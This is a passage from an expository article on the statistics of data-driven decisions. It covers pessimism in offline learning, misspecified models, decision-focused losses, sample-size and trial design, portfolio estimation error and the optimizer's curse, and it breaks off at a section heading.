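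Two further comparisons favour pessimism. If five of ten options, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one trial each, the upper bound on the gap is smaller for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, pessimism and optimism each had the smallest actual gap in half the problems with two options, but pessimism's share approached 100 per cent as the number of options grew.

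The other criterion divides the gap by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. By this criterion, the pessimistic rule is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while for the plug-in and optimistic rules the ratio can be arbitrarily large. But the criterion gives little weight to losses when the best option has few records, which is when pessimism does badly. The guarantees based on C* are also weak when the best policy is rare in the data. Pessimism is therefore easier to justify for records of competent doctors or drivers than for records of people who overlooked the best option.

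A planner who wants a small gap from the best policy might prefer a different rule from the pessimistic one. Suppose option A's value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and option B's between 0.3 and 0.7. The pessimistic rule picks A because its lower bound is higher. Yet choosing either option could leave a gap as large as 0.3, whereas picking each with probability one half limits the expected gap to 0.15. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show that guarding against a low value and guarding against a large gap can lead to different policies.

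### When the widths are too large

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that a pessimistic policy avoids actions with little data even if their true value is high. How much this costs depends on the widths. Suppose option A succeeds half the time and has 1,000 trials, while option B succeeds 60 per cent of the time and has 200. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives a width of 0.047 for A and 0.105 for B. The table shows what happens when the analyst multiplies both widths by a constant, using a normal approximation:

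| Multiple of the width | Chance of picking A, the worse option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plug-in) | 0.4% | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.013 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.066 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.097 |

The plug-in policy does best here because both options have enough data. Collecting more data on A alone makes the pessimistic policy worse. With 100,000 trials of A and the original formula, A's width falls almost to zero, and the policy's average loss rises from 0.013 to 0.05.

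As the multiple grows, the estimates stop affecting the choice and the policy picks the option with the most trials. This is a good rule if the records come mainly from an expert. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when the best option makes up two thirds of the data, the rule's average loss with 100 records is at most 0.003, and that this bound falls exponentially as records accumulate. But the rule can fail completely if the best option makes up less than half of the data. They also prove that no single width gives the pessimistic policy the best rate in both situations, so an analyst who does not know how good the recorded decisions were cannot tell which width is best.

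Valid widths are also hard to compute for complex models. For linear models, the analyst can calculate them from the recorded features. For neural networks, Jiang and Xie describe a common shortcut, which is to apply the linear formula to the last layer, but this no longer guarantees that the true value lies within the width. Many practitioners instead penalise departures from the policy that produced the data. A KL penalty gives some coverage, but Jiang and Xie consider it weak because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and the ratio itself can still be exponentially large.

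## When the assumed model is wrong

A model is misspecified when none of its parameter values describes the truth. More records reduce the chance errors in the estimates, and a pessimistic policy allows for those that remain, but neither helps with misspecification. As data accumulate, the estimates settle on the best-fitting version of the wrong model, and the plug-in policy becomes the best policy for that version instead of for the real problem.

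### A loss that more data cannot remove

As n grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the parameter θ† whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true one. Let C(a) be the true expected cost of decision a, let a* be the best decision, and let a(θ) be the decision that would be best if θ were true. The gap then has two parts:

gap = [C(a(θ̂)) − C(a(θ†))] + [C(a(θ†)) − C(a*)].

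The first part comes from sampling error and tends to zero as the sample grows. The second does not depend on the data. It is zero if the model is correct and usually positive otherwise.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example pays b = 9 for each unit of unmet demand and h = 1 for each unsold unit, but daily demand, measured in hundreds of units, is now equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. The best order is the 90th percentile of demand, 1.8. For an order q of up to 2, the expected cost is 0.90 + 2.5(q − 1.8)².

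The shop assumes that demand is exponential. The model's only parameter is the mean, and its maximum-likelihood estimate is the average recorded demand, which tends to the true mean of 1. Exponential demand with a mean of 1 exceeds 2.30 one day in ten, so the plug-in order tends to 2.30. Real demand never exceeds 2, so the shop always has stock left over. Its expected cost tends to 1.30, which is 45 per cent above the lowest possible cost of 0.90.

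The table compares the plug-in order with an order equal to the 90th percentile of the recorded demands. It shows the average gap as a share of the lowest possible cost:

| Days of records | Plug-in order from the exponential model | 90th percentile of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 21% |
| 100 | 45% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 0.1% |

The loss here arises because the model converts an accurate estimate of mean demand into the wrong 90th percentile. If the shop instead fits a normal distribution, which is also the wrong model for this uniform demand, its order tends to 1.74 and the permanent loss is only 1 per cent.

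### Choosing parameters by the cost of their decisions

An analyst who doubts the model can use sample average approximation, which uses no model and picks the decision that would have had the lowest average cost over the recorded days. For the shop, this is the 90th percentile of recorded demand, which tends to 1.8 as the number of days grows.

Integrated estimation keeps the model but, like the direct optimisation described earlier, minimises cost on the data. It picks the parameter whose decision would have cost least. The shop's order is 2.30 times the parameter, so any order can be reached by varying the parameter. The order that would have cost least on the records is again their 90th percentile, which tends to 1.8, so the parameter tends to 1.8/2.30, or 0.78. This is 22 per cent too low as an estimate of mean demand, but it leads to the right order.

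The two methods agree here because each order corresponds to exactly one parameter value. They differ when there are more decisions than parameters. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023), Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues simulated a shop with five products and one unknown parameter, θ. Demand for product j was normal with mean jθ and standard deviation 1, but the wrong model used standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The plug-in policy therefore ordered too much of the first four products.

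Lowering θ reduces those four orders, but it reduces the fifth product's order most, and that order was already right. With unlimited data, the plug-in orders would roughly double the expected cost, and integrated estimation would remove only about a tenth of the excess. Sample average approximation would remove all of the excess because it chooses each order separately.

Sample average approximation can also fail when the decision depends on observed features. If no two recorded days have exactly the same weather forecast, a rule that sets each day's order equal to that day's actual demand looks perfect on the records but gives no order for a new forecast. The analyst has to restrict which rules are allowed, for example by using a model. A model also makes it easier to satisfy constraints, such as limited storage space, for every possible forecast.

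### The price of ignoring a correct model

If demand is exponential with mean θ, the earlier formulas give an average gap of about 2.65θ/n for the plug-in order and 4.5θ/n for the 90th percentile of the records. With 100 days of records, these gaps are about 1.2 and 2.0 per cent of the optimal cost. In this example, therefore, using the percentile when the exponential model is correct adds much less to the cost than using the plug-in order when the model is wrong.

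Elmachtoub and colleagues' 2023 paper proves that a correct model improves the whole distribution of the gap as well as its average. One random loss stochastically dominates another if, for every level x, it is at least as likely to exceed x. A loss can have a lower average than another without being dominated by it. For example, a loss that always equals 1 has a lower average than one that is equally likely to be ½ or 2, but it is more likely to exceed ½.

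When the model is correct and n is large, the plug-in policy is the least likely to lose more than any given amount, followed by integrated estimation and then sample average approximation. In the exponential example with 100 days of records, the plug-in order has a 5 per cent chance of losing more than about 4.4 per cent of the optimal cost. The percentile order has the same chance of losing more than about 7.5 per cent.

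The proof starts from the square law. The task Hessian is the same for the plug-in policy and integrated estimation, so the two differ only in the distribution of their errors. In large samples, both errors are roughly normal, and maximum likelihood reaches the Cramér–Rao limit, the smallest possible covariance. A smaller covariance makes the gap less likely to exceed any given level. Integrated estimation does at least as well as sample average approximation because it searches only among decisions that the model can produce, and the best decision is one of them.

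If the model is wrong, the order of the methods reverses. The gap of sample average approximation tends to zero, while the gaps of the other two methods usually have positive limits, and the plug-in policy's limit is at least as large as that of integrated estimation. The reversal follows from the definitions, because integrated estimation converges to the parameter in the model with the lowest true cost, which cannot exceed the cost at θ†.

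The simulations showed both rankings with as few as 10 to 50 samples, in stock-ordering and portfolio problems. The ranking reversed gradually as Elmachtoub and colleagues moved the assumed standard deviations further from the true ones.

The theorem for a correct model requires smooth expected costs. Unless decisions depend on features, its assumptions also imply that the model has no more parameters than there are decisions. According to the paper, a correct model may need so many parameters that a smaller, wrong model performs better in finite samples.

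### How wrong the model has to be

Taken literally, the large-sample result says that the plug-in policy goes from best to worst as soon as the model is wrong by any amount. In their 2025 paper, Elmachtoub and colleagues replaced this abrupt switch with a comparison that depends on how wrong the model is. They expand the plug-in policy's gap around θ†:

gap ≈ κ + g·(θ̂ − θ†) + ½(θ̂ − θ†)ᵀH†(θ̂ − θ†),

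where κ is the permanent loss, and g and H† are the slope and curvature of the true cost at θ†. The three terms are of order 1, 1/√n and 1/n.

Integrated estimation does better on both of the larger terms. Its permanent loss is never higher than the plug-in policy's, and its 1/√n term is zero because the true cost is flat around the parameter it converges to. The plug-in policy's 1/√n term averages zero, so it makes the loss less predictable but doesn't raise the average loss. In the uniform example, κ is 0.40, the slope is 2.30, and the 1/√n term has a standard deviation of 0.13 with 100 days of records. A shop that happens to underestimate mean demand does better than one that estimates it exactly, because its order is closer to 1.8.

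The plug-in policy can still have the smaller 1/n term. This matters if κ is small, as a nearly exponential example shows. Suppose that the true 90th percentile of demand is 2.4 times the mean instead of 2.3, and that everything else is as in the exponential case. The cost curve has curvature 1/θ at the best order, so the permanent loss is ½ × 0.1² × θ, or 0.005θ, about 0.2 per cent of the optimal cost. The average gaps are

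- plug-in order: 0.005θ + 2.65θ/n
- percentile order: 4.5θ/n.

The average losses from the plug-in order and the percentile order are equal at n = 370 days, so a shop with less than a year of daily records does better on average with the plug-in order, even though its model is slightly wrong. With 100 days of records, the chance of losing more than 7.5 per cent of the optimal cost is about 2 per cent for the plug-in order and 5 per cent for the percentile order. With 1,000 days, the chance of losing more than 0.75 per cent is about 12 per cent for the plug-in order and 5 per cent for the percentile order.

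The theorems in the 2025 paper compare the probabilities that each method's gap exceeds a level t:

| Model | Integrated estimation | Plug-in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | Much less likely to exceed t when t lies between the two permanent losses, and never much more likely at higher levels | No proven advantage |
| Slightly wrong | Still better between the two permanent losses | Less likely to have a very large gap |
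| Correct | No proven advantage | Less likely to exceed every positive t |

All these statements allow for a statistical error that vanishes as n grows. When the model is slightly wrong, neither method is always better across a range of intermediate levels.

The bounds hold for every sample size, but they are not very informative for small samples. They limit a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1. With q parameters and n samples, the error terms include one of order q^(9/4)/√n. Ignoring constants, this term falls below 1 only after about 1,400 samples when q = 5. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying what matters than for choosing a method at a particular sample size.

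The effect of a wrong model depends on how large its error is relative to the noise in the data. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) shows that when misspecification is severe relative to the noise, sample average approximation performs best and the plug-in policy worst. In the nearly exponential example, the break-even error in the percentile is about 0.19 times mean demand with 100 days of records but only 0.019 times with 10,000, so a model that is good enough for a small data set may be too crude for a large one. When the error is small, the choice of method may hardly matter. In simulations for *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) with a slightly wrong model, the plug-in policy's gap was similar to that of the paper's proposed method, which had the smallest gap in most settings.

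### When the model predicts costs from features

Misspecification is particularly likely when a planner predicts many costs from observed features. In the shortest-path experiment described earlier, SPO+, the tractable substitute for integrated estimation, found lower-cost routes than the plug-in policy when both used a linear model that was too simple. But Hu and colleagues point out that even the best policy in a poor class can still perform badly.

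Using a more flexible model, such as the kernel model in the same experiment, can work better than fitting a poor model differently. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* cites Bertsimas and Kallus, who used nearest-neighbour and kernel methods to estimate the distribution of outcomes from past cases with similar features, and proved that the resulting decisions become optimal as data accumulate.

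Sometimes the planner needs a simple model, for example so that staff can see how each feature affects the decision. Integrated estimation is then attractive but hard to compute. When costs are linear, a small change in the estimates changes the best decision only at ties, so the decision's cost has zero slope almost everywhere. Standard training methods rely on that slope, so they cannot make progress.

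Decision-focused losses replace this step-shaped function with one that is easier to minimise. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) explains that one of them, SPO+, is a convex upper bound on the loss from each decision. Because SPO+ is convex, its minimum can be found efficiently for linear models. But Hu and colleagues note that minimising SPO+ is guaranteed to lead to the best policy only if the model is correct, and in that case they expect the plug-in policy to do better.

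Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, proposed a loss with a guarantee for wrong models. Let t be the predicted cost vector, y the actual one, and z(t) the decision with the lowest predicted cost. Let V(t) be that lowest predicted cost. The actual cost of the decision, yᵀz(t), is exactly the rate at which V changes as t moves in the direction of y. Gupta and Huang approximate this rate over a small step w:

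loss = [V(t) − V(t − wy)]/w.

Suppose the decision z can be any number between −1 and 1 and the actual cost per unit is y = 1. As the prediction t rises past zero, the decision switches from +1 to −1, and so does its cost. With w = 0.5, the new loss falls steadily from 1 at t = 0 to −1 at t = 0.5, so a training algorithm can use its slope. The loss is never below the decision's actual cost.

Their guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that any model in the class can produce. If the permitted decisions form a region with flat faces and M corners, and w shrinks like 1/√n, the average extra cost is at most of order

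√(ν·ln(M + 1)/n),

where ν measures the complexity of the model class. The bound holds even if every model in the class is wrong. According to Gupta and Huang, no earlier loss that gradient methods can minimise had such a guarantee. It requires the distribution of predictions to be smooth for each actual outcome, so that few predictions lie close to a tie. For more general sets of decisions, linear models have a proven rate of only n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, so halving the bound takes sixteen times the data.

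*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) bounds the gap for a different smoothed loss. The terms that smoothing adds to this bound shrink exponentially as the margin grows, so smoothing again matters mainly near ties.

In one of Gupta and Huang's simulations, a wrong model still contains an optimal policy. A planner observes a feature x, which is uniform between 0 and 2, and then decides whether to accept an offer. The expected cost of accepting is 2 − 4x up to x = 0.55 and −0.2 above that, so the planner should accept whenever x exceeds 0.5. No straight line matches this cost, but any falling line that crosses zero at 0.5 gives the right decision for every x.

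Least squares finds a different line because it fits the line to the cost everywhere. With unlimited data, its line crosses zero at about 1.14, so the planner rejects every offer with x between 0.5 and 1.14 and gives up about 42 per cent of the achievable benefit. In the simulations, the gap approached zero only with Gupta and Huang's loss functions, while SPO+ lost nearly as much from the wrong model as the plug-in policy did. When the true cost was a straight line, all the methods lost less than 0.6 per cent with only 20 samples.

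The new losses performed about as well as SPO+ on an ordinary shortest-path problem and clearly better on a harder one with two hidden good routes. Gupta and Huang also tested them on monthly returns from 12 industry portfolios. The features contained little information about future returns, so every method fell well short of the best achievable result, but the new losses came closest.

The guarantee applies to the model that minimises the new loss exactly, but an algorithm may not find that model. The loss is not convex, and minimising it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Gupta and Huang started their search from the SPO+ solution and, in the ordinary shortest-path problem, saw no sign that the search got stuck at a poor solution.

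## Deciding how many samples to collect, and of what

More data will not correct a wrong model, but if the model is adequate, an analyst can use a bound on the gap to choose a sample size. If the bound is A/n, A/ε samples are enough to keep the gap at or below ε. If the bound is B/√n, (B/ε)² samples are enough.

### Guessing the constants

The constants depend on facts that the analyst doesn't fully know before collecting data. Earlier sections derived three of them:

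| Decision | Constant | What the analyst has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, with an interior optimum | A = tr(HΣ)/2 | Task Hessian H and noise Σ |
| Two options, in many situations | A = f(0)σ²/2 | Density of near-ties f(0) and noise σ |
| Two options, a single choice, worst case | B = 0.17σ | Noise σ |

For the earlier shop with exponential demand, A is 2.65 times mean demand. If the mean is 100, A is 265, and limiting the average loss to 2 a day takes about 133 days of records. A shop that does not know the mean can estimate it from a pilot sample of, say, 20 days, which gives a standard error of about 22 per cent for the mean and the same relative error for A. The shop then computes n and records the remaining n − 20 days.

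Guessing A 22 per cent too high makes the sample 22 per cent too large. The same error in B makes it 49 per cent too large, because B is squared.

A pilot estimates the difference between two options poorly. If it shows a large difference by chance, the analyst may conclude that a few more samples will be enough to choose between them. The worst-case constant avoids this problem because it depends only on the noise. For success rates, the noise has a known maximum, so the analyst can set the sample size without a pilot.

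The computed n must also exceed any minimum sample size, such as the one needed to keep an unstable system under control.

### When samples cost money

Often there is no natural target ε, but the analyst knows what a sample costs and how often the policy will be used. Let c be the price of a sample and N the number of later uses. At the fast rate, the total cost is cn + NA/n. Setting its derivative to zero gives

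n = √(NA/c).

At the slow rate, the total is cn + NB/√n, and the best sample size is

n = (NB/(2c))^(2/3).

Suppose it costs the shop 50 to record one day's demand accurately, and it will use the resulting order for 1,000 days. With A = 265, the best sample size is about 73 days. Sampling then costs about 3,640, and the expected loss from imperfect orders is also about 3,640. The two are always equal at the optimum under the fast rate.

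A website that will show one of two designs to a million customers is an example of the slow rate. Testing both designs once costs 1, and the difference in revenue has a standard deviation of 10, so B is 1.7. The best number of paired tests is about 9,000, which cost about 9,000 and leave a worst-case expected loss of about 18,000. At the slow rate, the loss with the best number of tests is always twice the cost of sampling.

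If the number of uses, N, rises eightfold, the best sample size rises by a factor of 2.8 at the fast rate and 4 at the slow rate. At either rate, a policy that is used more often needs less data per use.

Rough guesses of A and B are good enough because the total cost changes little near its minimum. Guessing either one at four times its true value raises the total by only about 25 per cent. In the shop's case, an error of 22 per cent in the mean changes n by about 11 per cent and adds about 0.6 per cent to the total.

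### Many parameters: choosing a portfolio

An investor who splits money between cash and d risky assets has to estimate d average returns. Let μ be the vector of average monthly returns above the return on cash, Ω their covariance matrix and w the vector of amounts invested. In the mean-variance model, the investor maximises

wᵀμ − (g/2)wᵀΩw,

where g measures risk aversion. The best portfolio is w = Ω⁻¹μ/g, and its value is S²/(2g), where S² = μᵀΩ⁻¹μ. S is the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, its average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that return.

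Suppose the investor knows Ω but estimates μ by the average over n past months. The objective is exactly quadratic, so the square law holds without approximation:

gap = (μ̂ − μ)ᵀΩ⁻¹(μ̂ − μ)/(2g).

The error μ̂ − μ has covariance Ω/n, which cancels Ω⁻¹ and leaves 1/n for each asset. The average gap is therefore d/(2gn). Subtracting it from the attainable gain shows that the plug-in portfolio is worth (S² − d/n)/(2g) on average, while holding only cash is worth zero. The plug-in portfolio beats cash only if

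n > d/S².

For 25 assets and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15, that is about 1,100 months, or 93 years. Reaching 90 per cent of the attainable gain would take more than 900 years of data. Risk aversion affects neither figure, because a more cautious investor has both less to gain and less to lose.

*Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2005) derives this loss, and also the loss when the investor has to estimate the covariance matrix, for normally distributed returns. With an estimated covariance matrix, the plug-in portfolio's positions are too large on average, by 29 per cent with 25 assets and 120 months of data. In that case, if g = 3, the attainable gain is equivalent to a risk-free return of 0.4 per cent a month, while the average loss is 3.5 per cent a month with a known covariance matrix and 7.6 per cent with an estimated one. Having to estimate the matrix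 matters much less in long samples. By their formula, it raises the break-even point only from about 1,110 to about 1,220 months.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, used a stricter benchmark, dividing the money equally among the assets. With figures typical of US shares, they found that the plug-in portfolio needs about 3,000 months of data to beat this rule with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. The formula above gives a similar answer for 25 assets. If the equal split has a Sharpe ratio of 0.12 and the investor chooses the right total amount to invest, the plug-in portfolio has to make up the difference between 0.15² and 0.12², which takes 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months.

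An investor with less data can do better by scaling down the plug-in portfolio, much as Brainard's planner scales down an intervention. If the covariance matrix is known, the best multiple is S²/(S² + d/n). With 120 months of data, this is about 0.1, and the scaled portfolio earns about a tenth of the attainable gain instead of losing money. But the multiple depends on S, which the investor doesn't know. Kan and Zhou also show that adding a third holding, the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, can improve on any mix of cash and the plug-in portfolio.

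### Where to sample

An analyst can often choose what to measure as well as how much. Suppose each parameter needs its own samples, the errors are independent, and n_i samples go to parameter i. The average gap is then a sum of terms c_i/n_i, where c_i is half the parameter's diagonal entry in the task Hessian times the variance of one sample. An extra sample of parameter i reduces the gap by about c_i/n_i². If this saving is larger for one parameter than for another, moving a sample to it helps, so at the best allocation all the savings are equal. Therefore

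n_i is proportional to √c_i.

If a sample of parameter i costs p_i, then n_i should be proportional to √(c_i/p_i).

In the earlier quadratic example with two parameters, errors in θ₁ caused twelve times as much loss as errors in θ₀. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so θ₁ should get about 3.5 times as many samples as θ₀, or about 78 per cent of the total. With 100 samples in total, this gives an average gap of 0.020, compared with 0.026 for an equal split.

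Liu proves that a square-root rule is optimal for Markov decision processes with a KL penalty, even among methods that use earlier samples to choose each new one. A state-action pair has a high weight when its next state is hard to predict and matters for future rewards, and when errors there affect choices in states that the best policy often reaches. With K pairs, uniform sampling can lose up to K times as much as the best allocation.

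In simulations with an average of 100,000 samples per state-action pair, the rule reduced the loss by a factor of 2.57 in the two-machine problem and by factors of 1.52 and 2.23 in two randomly generated problems. The two-machine problem has five pairs, but only two have random outcomes, so uniform sampling wastes three fifths of the data. The weights depend on the unknown parameters, so Liu suggests estimating them from a pilot sample.

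In a dynamical system, the engineer cannot sample parameters separately because each input affects the estimates of many parameters at once. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore choose a sequence of inputs that minimises tr(HΓ⁻¹), where Γ measures how strongly the data vary in each direction, subject to a limit on the inputs' average squared size. Their method starts with random inputs, estimates the system, designs better inputs for that estimate, and repeats, with each round twice as long as the last. Once the data set is large enough, no method with the same input limit can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

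Wagenmaker and colleagues compare designing for the task with designs that estimate the whole system as accurately as possible, rather than with uniform sampling. In one example, all d state variables behave alike, but deviations in one of them are penalised much more heavily. Designing for the task then reduces the gap by a factor of order d. Compared with random inputs, the factor is of order d², even when the engineer has tuned the inputs' variances to the task. The advantage also appeared in simulations with 60,000 steps.

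Data from a controller that already performs well can be a poor substitute for a designed experiment. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that even if a controller's total loss while learning over T steps has the lowest possible order, √T, the policy computed from its data can have an optimality gap of order 1/√T. A designed experiment of the same length achieves a gap of order 1/T.

Tan and Frazier propose a procedure for smooth decisions that works with any set of possible experiments. For each experiment, the analyst computes tr(DΣDᵀ)/n, where D is the matrix of cross-derivatives and Σ is the noise covariance, and then picks the one with the lowest value. D depends on the unknown true parameters, so the analyst averages the result over many draws from a prior distribution. For a single decision, this gives nearly the same ranking as the task Hessian. With several decisions, it ignores differences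 in how sharply the cost function curves, so it can overemphasise decisions where mistakes raise the cost only slightly.

They tested the procedure on a seller who can try ten prices on 100 customers. The best design assigned more customers to prices near the revenue peak and to slightly higher prices at which about half the customers bought. Its average loss was 4 to 56 per cent lower than that of a uniform design across all eight versions of the problem, although the confidence intervals usually overlapped.

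In another test, a simulated health authority had to divide virus tests among three social groups without knowing how often their members met. It could learn this by tracing the contacts of infected people. With ten traces, the procedure assigned five and four to the two groups with the most contacts, and one to the third. Imperfect testing decisions then caused 37 extra infections on average, compared with 49 when the traces were split about equally. With 300 traces, the averages were 2.2 and 3.1.

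### Trial size: low loss or statistical power

Medical researchers usually choose the size of a trial by its statistical power, the probability that a hypothesis test will detect a difference of a given size. The test typically allows a 5 per cent chance of declaring a new treatment better when it is not, and researchers aim for a power of 80 or 90 per cent. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, instead propose choosing a trial size that keeps the average gap in outcomes between the chosen treatment and the best one below ε, even in the worst case.

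They compare two ways of using the results when each patient either recovers or does not. The first picks the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial, which is the plug-in policy. The second adopts the new treatment only if a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level favours it. These are the smallest numbers of patients per treatment that keep the worst-case gap below ε:

| ε | Plug-in policy | 5 per cent test |
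|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 |

The first column agrees closely with the worst-case formula. The difference between two success rates has a σ of at most √0.5, so the formula gives (0.17 × √0.5/0.01)², or about 145. The test needs about 24 times as many patients because it keeps the old treatment unless the evidence against it is strong. It therefore rejects moderately better treatments far too often.

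High power does not prevent large losses, because researchers calculate power at one chosen difference and the largest loss occurs at a smaller one. For example, detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80 per cent power takes 309 patients per treatment. If the true difference is 0.10, the average loss is 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02, but Manski and Tetenov calculate a worst-case loss of 0.034. By the worst-case formula, the plug-in policy would lose at most about 0.007 with the same number of patients.

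The follow-up paper *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies the method to a melanoma trial. Doctors assigned 971 patients to lymph node removal and 968 to regular ultrasound scans. The investigators wanted an 83 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in survival, so they accepted a 17 per cent chance of missing it. This amounts to an average loss of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085.

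The surgery can cause chronic swelling, which the paper treats as one fifth as bad as death within three years. This widens the range of possible outcomes after surgery and raises the largest possible variance from 0.25 to 0.36. Keeping the worst-case gap below 0.0085 then requires 244 patients per treatment, a quarter of the actual number. Without the side effect, the worst-case formula gives 200.

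Smaller trials are cheaper and faster, and researchers can use the savings to test more treatments. But the criterion limits only the average loss, so it allows frequent mistakes when treatments differ little. A regulator may also have reasons to treat the two kinds of error differently. The 2019 paper restricts its argument to treatments that doctors already use.

For more than two treatments or outcomes on a continuous scale, Manski and Tetenov derive simple bounds from Hoeffding's inequality. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and there are m treatments, ln(m)/ε² patients per treatment are always enough. For a trial of seven blood-pressure drugs with ε = 0.15, a slightly sharper version gives 81 patients per treatment, while the actual trial had between 178 and 188. The bounds are conservative: for two treatments and ε = 0.01, the best one gives 1,840 patients per treatment, although 145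 are enough when outcomes are binary.

When doctors will choose treatments separately for several groups of patients, larger groups should get more of the sample, but less than in proportion to their size. The bound on the overall loss is smallest when each group's sample size is proportional to its population share raised to the power 2/3. A group eight times as large as another therefore gets four times as many patients in the sample.

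All these calculations assume that the trial represents the patients doctors will later treat. Suppose a share κ of those patients could never have joined the trial and might respond completely differently to treatment. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound then includes an extra κ, which enrolling more patients cannot reduce. If κ is 2 per cent and ε is 0.05, the bound requires 197 patients per treatment instead of 74. If ε is 0.01, the bound cannot guarantee it at any trial size.

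## Checking a policy that has already been chosen

A shop that has chosen how much to order, or a hospital that has chosen a treatment rule, cannot observe how far its policy falls short of the best one, because the best policy depends on the true parameters. The chosen policy's estimated value is also a poor guide, because it tends to be too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures for options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, the highest of three by 0.85 and the highest of ten by 1.54. With ten options and a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate is therefore 0.077 too high on average. The suboptimality gap in this example is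 zero because all ten options are equally good.

The proof compares the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, to the truly best option. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the data, so if the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's overestimate averages zero. The chosen option's average overestimate therefore cannot be negative.

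The bias shrinks as the options move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 article reported. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation of three options with equally spaced true values:

| Spacing, in standard errors | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate, 2006 | Average overestimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
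| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Positively correlated errors also reduce the bias.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior mean. Suppose the true values of ten options vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate is then about 0.61 on average. Half the variance of the estimates is noise, so the analyst halves each estimate's distance from 0.50. This lowers the highest estimate to an average of 0.554, which is also the average true value of the option it belongs to.

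Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know which prior to use. An analyst who believes the true values have a standard deviation of 0.10 will shrink too little and still overestimate the winner by 0.03. Shrinkage also doesn't change which policy is chosen if all the estimates are equally precise, so it corrects the forecast without reducing the gap.

### Held-out samples

An analyst can evaluate a policy without a prior by using samples that were not used to choose it. For the shop, this means applying the order to m new days of demand and averaging the cost. The average is unbiased, with standard error σ/√m. But holding out 200 of 1,000 days of records leaves only 800 for estimation, which raises a gap of order 1/n by 25 per cent.

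Held-out samples no longer protect against overestimation if the analyst also uses them to choose the policy. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse this bias for several models scored on one validation set. A manager who tests ten equally good policies on the same held-out days and reports the best score again overestimates the chosen policy's performance, by up to 1.54 standard errors on average.

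A shop can use past demand to calculate how any order would have performed, but a hospital doesn't know how its patients would have fared under another treatment, so analysts often estimate the missing outcomes with a model. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers in *Management Science* from the past decade that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on this kind of model-based evaluation.

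A second model trained on separate data can still overstate the gain from a policy, because it can have the same bias as the model used to choose the policy. Suppose a group of refugees has a 20 per cent chance of finding work in every city, while the average refugee has a 30 per cent chance. A large city has many records of this group and a small one has hardly any. A regularised model, which pulls poorly supported estimates towards the average, will then predict nearly 30 per cent for the small city. The policy sends the group there, and a second model trained on the other half of the records makes the same error, so the evaluation shows a gain that doesn't exist.

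Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement in a setting where no policy could do better than random assignment. Model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60 per cent, and versions with bootstrapping also showed substantial gains. Published estimates of the gain on real refugee data range from 22 to 75 per cent. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the team behind one of those estimates developed an evaluation that does not depend on modelled outcomes.

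Inverse probability weighting avoids relying on modelled outcomes by using only the held-out people whose actual assignment matches the policy's choice. It weights each person by the inverse of the probability of that assignment, which the analyst must know. With ten equally likely cities, only about a tenth of the records match, so the standard error is roughly three times as large as it would be if all the records matched.

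Doubly robust evaluation reduces this noise by starting from a model's predictions and using the weighted records to correct them. It still requires choosing the policy on separate data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examines a policy chosen on the evaluation sample. In that case, refitting only the outcome model on other data can make the estimate more optimistic. The selected people tend to have had good luck, and a model fitted without their outcomes leaves that luck in the correction term. Relearning the policy in each fold of the data avoids this, but measures the average value of the learning procedure instead of the value of the policy already chosen.

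### Re-optimising on fresh samples

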